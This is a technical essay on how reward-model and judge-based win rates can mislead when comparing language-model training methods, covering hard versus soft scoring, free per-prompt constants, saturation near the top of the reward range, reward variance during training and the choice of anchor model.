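# Confounds in Reward-Model Win-Rate Comparisons Between Training Methods

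## What a win rate scored by a reward model measures

Developers of language models commonly compare two training methods by giving the same prompts to a model trained with each and having an evaluator choose the better answer to each prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts it wins, with a tie counting as half. The evaluator can be a person, a language model instructed to judge, or a reward model, which learns from human or AI preferences to score answers numerically. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call the human win rate the gold standard, but human raters are expensive and their verdicts vary with the size and make-up of the pool. Automatic evaluators are cheaper but have their own biases.

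### The training methods and the reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt, and researchers who train one on preferences call it a policy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the policy towards the kind of answer they preferred.

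*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect human choices between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train a policy, which starts as the fine-tuned model, to raise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from that model. The paper introduces direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

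The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two answers to it, and r(x, y) for the score of an answer. Then

P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 1 point gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 points gives 95 percent. To train the reward model, developers minimize

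loss = −average of log sigmoid(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

over their collection of human choices. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. A pair that the model scores 3 points the right way costs about 0.05, and one that it scores 3 points the wrong way costs about 3.05, so confident errors dominate the loss.

The formula was first used to rank sports teams. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that reward modeling applies it to much sparser data. In a public chatbot arena, where people vote between answers from different models, each model is compared many times; they cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modeling, the item being scored is a single answer to a single prompt, and it is typically compared only once, which is too little to estimate its score directly.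 A neural network therefore has to predict the score from the text. In a win-rate test, both policies write new answers, so every score is a prediction of this kind.

### Hard and soft win rates

There are two ways to turn scores into a win rate, and published results do not always make clear which one they use. The hard win rate counts the prompts on which the new policy's answer has the higher score. The soft win rate averages the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Suppose a new policy and a baseline, the existing method that it hopes to beat, each answer three prompts, with these invented scores:

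| Prompt | New policy | Baseline | Difference | Probability that the new answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain a tax form | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.731 |
| 2. Summarize an article | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.550 |
| 3. Fix a bug | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.047 |

The new policy scores higher on two of the three prompts, so its hard win rate is 67 percent. Its soft win rate is (0.731 + 0.550 + 0.047) / 3, or 44 percent. The two rules give different winners from the same scores because the hard rule gives the narrow win on the summary as much weight as the heavy loss on the bug.

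The soft form matches what a human evaluation estimates. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, computes its human win rates against a fixed competitor as wins plus half the ties, divided by all comparisons. This is a count, like the hard form, but each vote is sampled from a population whose members disagree. Suppose that on every prompt, 55 percent of people would prefer the new answer. One vote per prompt, averaged over many prompts, would give a win rate of about 55 percent. A reward model that had learned human preferences perfectly would score the new answer slightly higher every time, so its hard win rate would be 100 percent.

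*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the win rate as the average preference probability over prompts and over answers from both models. The probabilities come from a language-model judge, so this kind of win rate does not require a scalar reward. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemma model on 900 prompts, fine-tuning the judges to predict the spread of human preferences brought their win rates closer to the human win rate.

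A weakness of the soft win rate is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score in the table by four leaves the hard win rate at 67 percent but raises the soft win rate from 44 to 56 percent, which changes the winner. The answers are the same, but the predicted probabilities are more extreme. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order, since any strictly increasing transformation of the scores picks out the same best answer. That is a fair defense of using reward models to choose answers, and it favors the hard win rate. But they also accept that such a transformation can change the predicted probabilities, and the soft win rate is computed entirely from those. Anyone reporting a soft win rate should first check the probabilities against human choices.

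### The free constant for each prompt

Many papers report average reward alongside the win rate or in place of it. This needs care, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Take any reward model r and add a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two answers to the same prompt, c(x) appears in both scores and cancels in the difference, so it changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ only by c(x) as equivalent and show that they lead to the same optimal policy. Training will settle on some value of c(x), but the preference data don't determine which. Subtracting one overall average from all the scores doesn't remove c(x), because each prompt has its own unknown value.

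Comparisons between responses to different prompts would put scores for those prompts on a common scale, but preference datasets rarely contain them. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such a dataset provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

Suppose one team tests the new policy on prompts 1 and 2 above, and another tests the baseline on prompts 2 and 3. The new policy averages 1.25 and the baseline 1.15, so the new policy leads slightly. But the training loss permits subtracting 5 from both scores on prompt 1, which lowers the new policy's average to −1.25 and leaves the baseline's at 1.15. If both policies answer all three prompts, the new policy trails by 0.6 on average, no matter what constant is added to both scores on a prompt.

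*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures part of this effect in real reward models. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, between 34 and 64 percent of the variance in six reward models' scores was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt, compared with about zero for the human ratings. For two language-model judges that rated answers one at a time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 46 and 50 percent, so switching from a reward model to a judge does not remove the problem. All 17 released models tested also gave lower average rewards on longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, though the human ratings barely differed.

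They then gave five policies different subsets of the prompts, in 20 random assignments, and ranked the policies by average reward. For four of the twelve reward models, the ranking was always the same as when every policy got all the prompts. For the worst reward model, it changed in 12 of the 20. The free constant could plausibly explain these changes, but smaller prompt sets also add sampling noise, and subtracting each prompt's average reward did not reliably bring the rankings closer to those of a large language-model judge.

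The prompt-level part of a score can also carry information about quality. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings vary from prompt to prompt, subtracting it made all six reward models worse at picking out helpful answers from a mixed pool. Some reward models are trained on ratings of single answers, and their loss constrains the prompt-level constant by penalizing scores far from the rating. Giving both policies the same prompts is still the safe practice.

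### Why preference data lead to a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which evaluations of a policy can be based on preference data. They describe a comparison as having four parts: a distribution of prompts, two sources of answers, and a preference rule that gives the probability that one answer beats another. Whoever runs the test chooses the prompts and both sources of answers, but the preference rule comes from human raters or whatever stands in for them.

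They then impose two conditions on any evaluation of a policy against an opponent. One, preference-consistency, applies when there is a single prompt and each side has one fixed answer. It requires the evaluation to be a strictly increasing function of the probability that the policy's answer wins. Without this condition, a policy could score highly for an answer that people reject.

Prevalence-consistency requires a mixture's mark to be the weighted average of its parts' marks. If a policy behaves like policy A 70 percent of the time and like policy B the other 30 percent, its mark must be 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents, so each possible comparison counts in proportion to how often it would come up.

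Only one kind of evaluation meets both conditions:

average over prompts, policy answers and opponent answers of h(P(policy's answer beats opponent's answer)),

where h is some strictly increasing function. The proof is short. Preference-consistency settles the value in every one-prompt, one-answer case, and prevalence-consistency forces every larger case to be a weighted sum of those. If h leaves the probability as it is, the result is the ordinary soft win rate.

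Average reward belongs to the same family, with h as the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is the inverse of the sigmoid. Under Bradley-Terry, the logit of the win probability is r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so its average is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's. If the prompts and the opponent are fixed, the opponent's average reward is constant, so average reward and the logit win rate rank policies in the same order.

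The choice of h can still determine which policy wins. With the scores in the table multiplied by four, the new policy has a soft win rate of 56 percent but trails by 2.4 points in average reward. The one bad answer on the bug lowers average reward far more than win rate because a logit can fall without limit, while a probability cannot fall below zero.

The hard win rate counts a 51 percent chance of winning the same as a 99 percent chance, so it fails preference-consistency as a measure of human preference. It becomes an ordinary win rate if we take the reward model itself as the preference rule and treat the higher score as a certain win, but it then measures only agreement with the reward model's ordering.

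Some popular measures, such as ranking accuracy, are not win rates. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a fixed dataset for which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability, and the policy may hardly ever produce those answers itself. Chen and colleagues found that most leading preference-trained models of the time scored below 60 percent. They also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions once the policy had drifted far from its starting point.

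A win rate can be defined without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines one for policies that draw several answers and keep the best, and notes that the definition needs only the probability that one answer beats another, for the answers actually drawn. Bradley-Terry is needed to calculate that probability from two separate scores.

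### What the result leaves open

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem takes the preference rule as given. If the rule is bad, the win rate is still well-formed, but it measures preference under a bad rule. A learned rule can be bad in several ways.

The Bradley-Terry model may not fit people's preferences, because it requires more than a consistent order. Zhang and Ranganath note that if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A must beat C about 77.8 percent of the time, because the log odds have to add up. Real preferences need not follow this rule. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) turns it into an exact test. Scores that reproduce the preferences exist only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, such as A to B to C and back to A. Otherwise, training produces an approximation, which can reverse the order that people would give after careful thought.

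A reward model can fit raters' choices well and still misjudge quality. If hurried raters consistently favour familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly. The reward model will then score the worse answer higher whenever the habit outweighs the difference in quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which rewording an answer without changing its meaning changes which answer scores higher.

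The theorem also doesn't explain why a policy won. Zhang and Ranganath's experiments are a good warning because their setup ruled out a wrong evaluator. They trained a judge that reads both answers together, then used it both to label the training preferences and to score the final test. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, reinforcement learning on a learned reward model won between 55 and 70 percent of comparisons with the starting model, depending on the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. Replacing the learned reward with the judge itself should have improved the win rates, but they fell to between 42 and 55 percent.

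They favor poor optimization as the explanation. Across all their variants, training loss tracked the win rate closely, while the source of the preference signal and the strength of the penalty showed no clear relation to it. A reader who used those win rates to judge the training signals would have concluded that a perfect signal is worse than an imperfect one.

### Confounds

A confound is a difference between the two sides of a comparison, other than the one being studied, that could produce the result by itself. Suppose a company trained its baseline two years ago on the prompts users were sending then. It now trains a new model with a new method on last month's prompts, and tests both models on this week's. The new model wins 60 percent of the time. Even if that figure is accurate, the new method may have contributed nothing, because the old method might have done just as well with last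 month's prompts. To find out, the company could train a model with the old method on last month's prompts and compare it with the new model.

That example is a case of mismatch, a difference between a model's training and test conditions. The prompts can differ, as can their format and the source of the example answers. When a new method happens to train under conditions closer to those of the test, part of its gain comes from correcting the mismatch rather than from aiming for better answers.

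The other confound is saturation, in which the baseline already scores so close to the top of the reward model's usable range that further improvement barely raises the score. Two methods that improve answers equally can therefore have different win rates if one is compared with a baseline well below the top of the range and the other with a baseline close to it.

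## How a baseline near the top of the reward range distorts win rates

The effect of saturation on a win rate depends on how the evaluator's scores are converted into wins. Headroom is the distance between the baseline's score and the highest score the evaluator can give on the same prompt. Ties at a maximum score or a lack of headroom can make a large improvement look modest by holding the win rate down. Closely packed scores have the opposite effect under hard scoring, which counts any lead as a full win, so a tiny lead can produce a lopsided result.

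### Ties at the maximum score

Many evaluators have a top mark. A language-model judge may rate answers from 1 to 10, a program that checks answers gives 1 or 0, and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, gives full marks to any answer that meets them all. Suppose a share s of the baseline's answers already have the top mark. The best a rival can do on those is tie, for half a win. Even a perfect rival therefore has a win rate of at most

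W = (1 − s) × 1 + s × ½ = 1 − s/2.

If s is 0.8, the limit is 60 percent, which most readers would take for a modest improvement.

Real rivals fall short of perfection. Let t be the share of the rival's answers that have the top mark, and suppose the two models are evenly matched on prompts where neither gets it. The rival wins outright with probability t(1 − s), ties with probability ts, and wins half of the remaining (1 − t)(1 − s). Adding these up, with ties at half, gives

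W = ½ + (t − s)/2.

A method that cuts the share of imperfect answers from 60 to 30 percent wins 65 percent of the time, while one that cuts it from 20 to 10 percent wins only 55 percent, even though both halve the share. Dropping the ties would bring the win rates much closer together, to 71 and 68 percent, but the second figure would be based on only 28 percent of the prompts.

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two language-model judges gave the maximum score to machine translations from seven test sets. The judges scored candidate translations of the same sentence either one at a time or in groups. When scoring one at a time, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the maximum to between 28 and 64 percent of candidates, depending on the test set, and DeepSeek-R1 to between 19 and 47 percent. When scoring in groups, Gemini gave it to between 22 and 40 percent and DeepSeek to between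 3 and 13 percent. If ties count as half a win, a rival's win rate could not exceed 68 percent against a baseline with the maximum on 64 percent of its translations, or 93 percent against a baseline with the maximum on 13 percent.

Some of those translations may have deserved full marks. But on a set full of idioms, slang and specialist terms, the judges often failed to score an expert human translation above a weak model's best attempt. Gemini scored the expert translation higher 51 percent of the time when it scored translations one at a time and 89 percent when it scored them together, compared with 47 and 82 percent for DeepSeek. The accuracy measure counts ties as errors, so in some of these failures the judge probably gave both translations the same score.

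A scalar reward model rarely produces exact ties, because its scores are continuous, but it may still be unable to tell the answers apart. On the same difficult set, two scalar models picked the human translation 47 and 59 percent of the time. When a scalar model chooses between good answers almost at random, this pulls the win rate towards 50 percent just as ties do, but readers can't detect the problem by counting ties.

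### Headroom under soft scoring

A soft win rate has a ceiling even when no answers tie. If the baseline's answer scores h below the maximum reward, a competing answer can lead by at most h, so its probability of winning under the Bradley-Terry model is at most sigmoid(h). If h is 0.4 on every prompt, the win rate cannot exceed 60 percent.

Average headroom can give too high an estimate of this ceiling. Suppose half the prompts have no headroom and the other half have 4 units. The average is 2, and sigmoid(2) is 88 percent, but the highest possible win rate is 74 percent, the average of 50 and 98 percent. Large headroom on some prompts cannot make up for the lack of it on others, because a win probability cannot go above 100 percent.

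Like every soft win rate, the ceiling depends on the scale of the scores. If the baseline scores 0.4 units below the maximum, multiplying all scores by four raises the ceiling from 60 to 83 percent. A judge's ratings from 1 to 10 are not log odds, so this calculation does not apply to them directly.

Finding the top of the range is harder. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study rubrics on which a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10. They measure a criterion's saturation by taking its average score over a group of answers, weighted toward those with higher overall rewards, and dividing by 10. They prove that differences between answers cannot determine this number. Adding the same constant to every answer's score on one criterion leaves the differences and overall rewards unchanged, provided the scores stay within range, but it changes the saturation by a tenth of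 the constant. For example, answers that score 4 and 5 differ by as much as answers that score 8 and 9, but the better answer is 5 points below the maximum in the first pair and 1 point below it in the second.

This is closely related to the free constant in Bradley-Terry scores, and it means that neither a list of wins and losses nor the preference pairs that trained the reward model can show whether the baseline was saturated. Checking for saturation requires looking at the scores themselves.

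When a scalar reward model has no stated maximum, a practical substitute is the best score among many answers to the same prompt, preferably including some from stronger models. Subtracting the baseline's score from that best score cancels the free constant and estimates the headroom. This estimate can be too low because an unsampled answer may score higher.

A response can also score high overall and still have plenty of headroom on the one criterion that matters. In an example that Huang and colleagues selected, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK. A model trained with fixed criterion weights wrote a third-person profile of him instead. The profile scored 2 out of 10 for writing in the first person as Tong Chi Ming, but between 7.8 and 9.0 on the other five criteria. A model trained with their method, which shifts weight towards criteria with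 more headroom, scored 10 on the first-person criterion and lost no more than 0.2 points on any other. Across six benchmarks, the method beat the best fixed weighting by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model.

### Closely packed scores under hard scoring

Hard scoring ignores the size of a lead, so what matters is how large the lead is compared with the variation in scores. Suppose the new policy's scores and the baseline's follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations sA and sB, and the new policy's average is higher by some gap. The difference between two scores is then also normal. Its average is the gap and its standard deviation is √(sA² + sB²). The new policy wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

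W = Φ(gap / √(sA² + sB²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

If the mean rewards differ by 0.3 and both standard deviations are 1, the win rate is 58 percent. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the win rate is 86 percent, though the average improvement is the same. The soft win rate rises only from about 55 to 57 percent, because a lead of 0.3 points means only a small preference.

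*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) uses an identity that explains this without relying on the normal distribution. Under hard scoring, the win rate is the average percentile of the new policy's answers within the baseline's score distribution on the same prompt. A gain of 0.3 points overtakes few of the baseline's answers if their scores are spread widely, and most of them if the scores are bunched together.

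A transformation that keeps the scores in order leaves the hard win rate unchanged, so squeezing the scale near the top doesn't necessarily inflate it. Inflation requires answers that really do score alike, plus a small advantage that persists from prompt to prompt. That advantage could be a slight improvement in quality, but it could just as easily be a stylistic habit that the reward model scores higher.

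Reward models do make distinctions of this kind. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. Skywork, a popular reward model, scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, slightly below a player who had not won anything that year. A policy that always named Djokovic would beat one that always named Farah every time, although its answer is no better. Soft scoring would not help, since an 18-point lead gives a win probability of almost exactly 100 percent.

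### Average reward and win rate in published results

Rearranging the formula gives a way to test published results. Dividing the gap in average reward by Φ⁻¹(W), the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the win rate, gives the implied standard deviation of the difference between the two policies' scores. This calculation assumes that the differences are roughly normal, but it doesn't require the two policies' scores to be independent. They aren't independent when both policies answer the same prompt, because whatever makes that prompt score high or low affects both scores.

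*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for many training methods, using a reward model in place of the true preferences. The paper compares each trained model with the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures. KTO is another preference-optimization method, and RPO is the paper's own family of methods.

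| Starting model and method | Starting average | Trained average | Gap | Win rate | Implied standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, DPO | 5.284 | 5.503 | 0.219 | 70.5% | 0.41 |
| 8B, KTO | 5.284 | 5.453 | 0.169 | 65.8% | 0.42 |
| 8B, RPO with squared loss, four answers per prompt | 5.284 | 5.445 | 0.161 | 60.1% | 0.63 |
| 8B, online RPO | 5.284 | 5.660 | 0.376 | 78.6% | 0.47 |
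| 70B, DPO | 5.469 | 5.805 | 0.336 | 81.7% | 0.37 |
| 70B, KTO | 5.469 | 5.657 | 0.188 | 68.9% | 0.38 |

A gain of only 0.219 points came with a win rate of 70.5 percent. If the raw scores were log odds and their differences roughly symmetrical, the soft win rate would be about 55 percent, so the published figure is almost certainly a hard win rate. The answers' scores were close enough for a fifth of a point to decide many comparisons.

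Average reward and win rate can also differ on the size of an improvement. KTO and the squared-loss version of RPO brought the 8B model to almost the same average reward, but their win rates differ by nearly 6 points. DPO raised the 70B model's average reward less than online RPO raised the 8B model's, but it had the higher win rate. The 70B model started from a higher average, and the implied spread was smaller, as expected from closely packed scores. I would not rely heavily on this last comparison, because each 70B result comes from a single run.

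These results also do not show that the 70B model had reached a ceiling. On a second set of prompts, where it started at 5.671, one round of online RPO raised its average to 5.992 and three rounds raised it to 6.157. Its average on those prompts therefore had room to rise by at least 0.486 points.

Methods with similar win rates can also have quite different average rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of collecting preference pairs for repeated rounds of DPO in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The first took both answers from the latest policy, while the second took one from the latest policy and one from the starting model. After two rounds, their win rates against the starting model were 86.95 and 86.83 percent, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. Both measures came from a reward model's scores.

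The paper's two average rewards for the third round have probably been swapped. They are printed as −2.63 for pairs from the latest policy and −0.02 for mixed pairs, which would mean that mixed pairs had raised the average by 4 points in one round. But according to the text, the rewards from mixed pairs changed relatively little in that round. The main results also give −0.02 for ordinary three-round DPO, whose win rate of 91.30 percent is almost identical to the 91.24 percent for pairs from the latest policy. If the rewards were swapped, pairs from the latest policy have an average reward of −0.02 and a win rate of 91.24 percent, while mixed pairs have an average reward of −2.63 and a win rate of 89.44 percent.

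When the win rate levels off near 100 percent while rewards can still rise, the likely cause is a weak opponent, not a baseline near the top of the reward range. One extra point of reward raises the win probability from 50 to 73 percent in an even match, but only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent for a policy that already leads by 5 points.

### Slow training when rewards barely differ

Saturation can also affect a comparison during training. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. When the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, each score is close to the average and the policy hardly changes.

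*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards for the starting policy's answers to a prompt. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower limit tenfold. The result holds however accurately the reward model ranks the answers, because accuracy depends only on their order.

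They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences correctly ranked pairs of the language model's own answers between 59 and 66 percent of the time. A sixth kept ArmoRM's order exactly but shrank the differences between scores. Its scores had a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Despite its perfect accuracy, training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly.

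Across these reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. With longer training, the imperfect reward models lost some of their advantage, as the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

A win rate measured after a fixed number of training steps can therefore be higher for the method that trains faster, even if the slower one would have caught up. Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates one policy's answers well may give nearly all of another's similar scores, so two methods that start from different models may train at different speeds even with the same reward model.

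Some training methods rescale the rewards, which speeds up training but can also amplify noise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Two answers with rewards of 0.96 and 0.97 then get training signals of −1 and +1, the same as if their rewards had been 0.1 and 0.9. If the difference of 0.01 is noise, the policy trains on it as strongly as it would on a real difference of 0.8. Answers with identical rewards still provide no signal.

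Viswanathan and colleagues argue that reward variance between better and worse answers helps training, while variance between equally good answers gives the policy something useless to exploit. This seems right, and it is compatible with the theorem, which shows that too little variance slows training but not that more variance improves the answers.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small example of how saturation can hurt training. An 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed accuracy test, but late in training its rewards were nearly constant within every group of answers examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied its scores more, and a separate evaluator rated the policy trained with it higher. The check covered only eight groups of four answers for each judge, so it illustrates the problem more than it tests for it.

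### Ranking answers that are already excellent

Preference optimization pushes policies towards the answers that evaluators find hardest to rank. Zhang and colleagues analyse an idealized case of reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, where β is the penalty's strength. They express each reward as a percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the starting policy's answers, so that training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). If β is 0.1, about 63 percent of the trained policy's answers rank in the top tenth of the starting policy's answers. A comparison of two such policies therefore depends mostly on how well the evaluator can rank answers within that tenth.

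Experiments suggest that an evaluator may compare strong answers poorly. The experiments used a language model to check answers against each criterion in a rubric, then compared the resulting preferences with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2 percent of answer pairs from a weaker model, but on only 40.3 percent of pairs from a stronger one.

The second figure isn't worse than guessing, because ties counted as errors and a rubric can easily give two good answers the same score. Answers from the stronger model may also have been closer in quality, which would make them harder for any evaluator to separate, and GPT-4.1's preferences between excellent answers may be unreliable. Still, a win rate based on those rubrics would have been much less informative about the stronger model's answers than the rubrics' overall accuracy suggests. Scalar reward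 models need the same test, on pairs of answers from the policies being compared.

### Reporting and reducing saturation

The easiest remedy is to publish more of the evaluator's existing output. Papers should report wins, ties and losses separately, along with the share of each policy's answers that receive the maximum score. The mean and standard deviation of the per-prompt score difference would let readers see whether a high win rate reflects a large improvement or a tiny one repeated across many prompts. Papers should also report estimated headroom for each prompt, because an average can hide a large group of prompts with none.

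Researchers can then compute the win rate separately for prompts with plenty of headroom. They should choose those prompts using one set of baseline answers and run the comparison on a fresh set. Otherwise they will select some prompts only because the baseline happened to write an unusually poor answer, which will inflate the new policy's win rate.

Treating small score differences as ties prevents some trivial wins, but it also makes the evaluator miss some real differences. Viswanathan and colleagues calculate this trade-off for a simple model in which answers fall into distinct levels of quality and noise in the scores never reverses the order of two levels. If ε is the largest difference that counts as a tie, as a fraction of the distance between neighbouring levels, the evaluator detects a real one-level difference with probability 1 − ε²/2 and correctly declares a tie between equal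 answers with probability ε(2 − ε). With ε at zero, it detects every real difference but also picks a winner between every pair of equal answers. With ε at two-thirds, it detects 78 percent of one-level differences and declares a tie for 89 percent of equal pairs.

Real reward models' scores aren't divided into marked levels. The method estimates the noise in the scores by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then groups answers whose scores it cannot reliably separate. On a benchmark of prompts with several equally good answers, this greatly reduced false distinctions between answers, with a modest loss of real ones.

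A tolerance adds ties, which still lower the win rate, so it cannot replace an evaluator that better distinguishes between high-scoring answers. Zhang and colleagues improved their evaluator by repeatedly showing a language model the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and asking it to add rubric criteria that separated them. For one medical prompt, two answers tied until the model added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one answer met. Using four pairs of strong answers raised agreement with GPT-4.1 on the stronger model's answers from 40.3 to 49.2 percent, though many errors and ties remained.

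For AI agents, *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the recorded steps of two attempts, because success rates discard information and saturate. For written answers, scoring them together had the largest effect of any remedy discussed here, at least for the translation judges that Yang and colleagues tested. Scores given in a group are relative to that group, so both policies' answers to a prompt must be scored in the same group.

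## How the choice of opponent changes the result

Researchers can compare two training methods directly by judging their answers against each other. They can also compare them indirectly by testing each against the same third model, called an anchor, and seeing which wins more often. Public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an anchor to save money, because comparing 20 models with one outside anchor takes 20 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 190. Papers on training methods often use the starting model as the anchor for every method they test. An indirect comparison can hide a large difference between two methods, or even favor the one that loses the direct comparison.

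### Two methods that each beat a weak anchor

Suppose the anchor is an ordinary fine-tuned model, and method A samples 19 answers from it and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest (best-of-n). If the same reward model judges the test, method A beats the anchor about 95 percent of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that all 20 answers in the comparison come from the same model and are equally likely to be the best, and 19 of them belong to method A. In general, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), and ties lower it.

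Method B writes a better answer than any the anchor can produce on 95 percent of prompts, but writes nonsense on the other 5 percent. Its hard win rate against the anchor is also 95 percent. In a direct comparison, method B beats method A 95 percent of the time. Comparing each method with the anchor doesn't show this advantage because hard scoring ignores the size of a win.

Even when two methods have visibly different win rates against the anchor, the gap can greatly understate the difference between them. Best-of-99 beats the anchor 99 percent of the time, only 4 points more than best-of-19, but it beats best-of-19 directly 84 percent of the time (99 out of 118 cases). Theoretical guarantees also depend on the opponent. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) extends guarantees on best-of-n's win rate against the starting model to other opponents,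 but these guarantees weaken the more an opponent favors answers that the starting model rarely writes.

A weak anchor also makes small differences harder to detect. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and, on every prompt, one method has a 95 percent chance of beating the anchor and the other has a 96 percent chance. Those are odds of 19 to 1 and 24 to 1, so the second method beats the first with odds of 24 to 19, or 56 percent of the time. With 750 prompts, the direct win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 6-point lead over 50 percent is more than three standard errors. The difference between the two anchor win rates is only 1 point, which is smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 points.

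### When a different anchor reverses the order

Zhang and Ranganath prove that if Bradley-Terry holds, the policy that always writes the highest-scoring answer has the best win rate against every opponent. Real policies don't always write that answer, so which of two policies has the higher win rate can depend on the opponent.

An example in Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, has three possible answers to a prompt, with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A steady policy always gives the middle answer. An uneven policy gives the worst answer two-thirds of the time and the best answer one-third of the time. Their soft win rates against two different anchors are:

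| Anchor | Steady policy | Uneven policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the worst answer | 67% | 63% |
| Always gives the best answer | 18% | 23% |

The steady policy has a higher win rate than the uneven policy against the weak anchor but a lower one against the strong anchor. A decent answer beats the weak anchor most of the time, so the uneven policy's excellent answers add little. Against the strong anchor, only those excellent answers have an even chance of winning. When the two policies are compared directly, the steady policy wins only 50.5 percent of the time, and the uneven policy has a slightly higher average reward. These results don't require noise, a biased evaluator or inconsistent preferences, so they apply fully to scalar reward models.

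### How much an anchor can tell

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the anchor matters when a language model is the judge. Five judges each compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons in total. Of these prompts, 500 are difficult queries, many about programming and mathematics, and 250 ask for creative writing. For each judge, the researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons to get a reference ranking. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the only anchor.

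Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs in the same order in both, minus the share in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 0.818. These values correspond to about 5 of the 231 model pairs being in the wrong order with Gemma as the anchor, and about 21 with o3.

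The strongest model was the worst anchor for all five judges. Evidence about weak anchors is more mixed. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor anchor when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, but better than average with two of the other judges. However, the judges also disagreed about how the models ranked. On AlpacaEval, with 11 models, Falcon 40B, an early open model, was by far the worst anchor, with a tau of 0.600.

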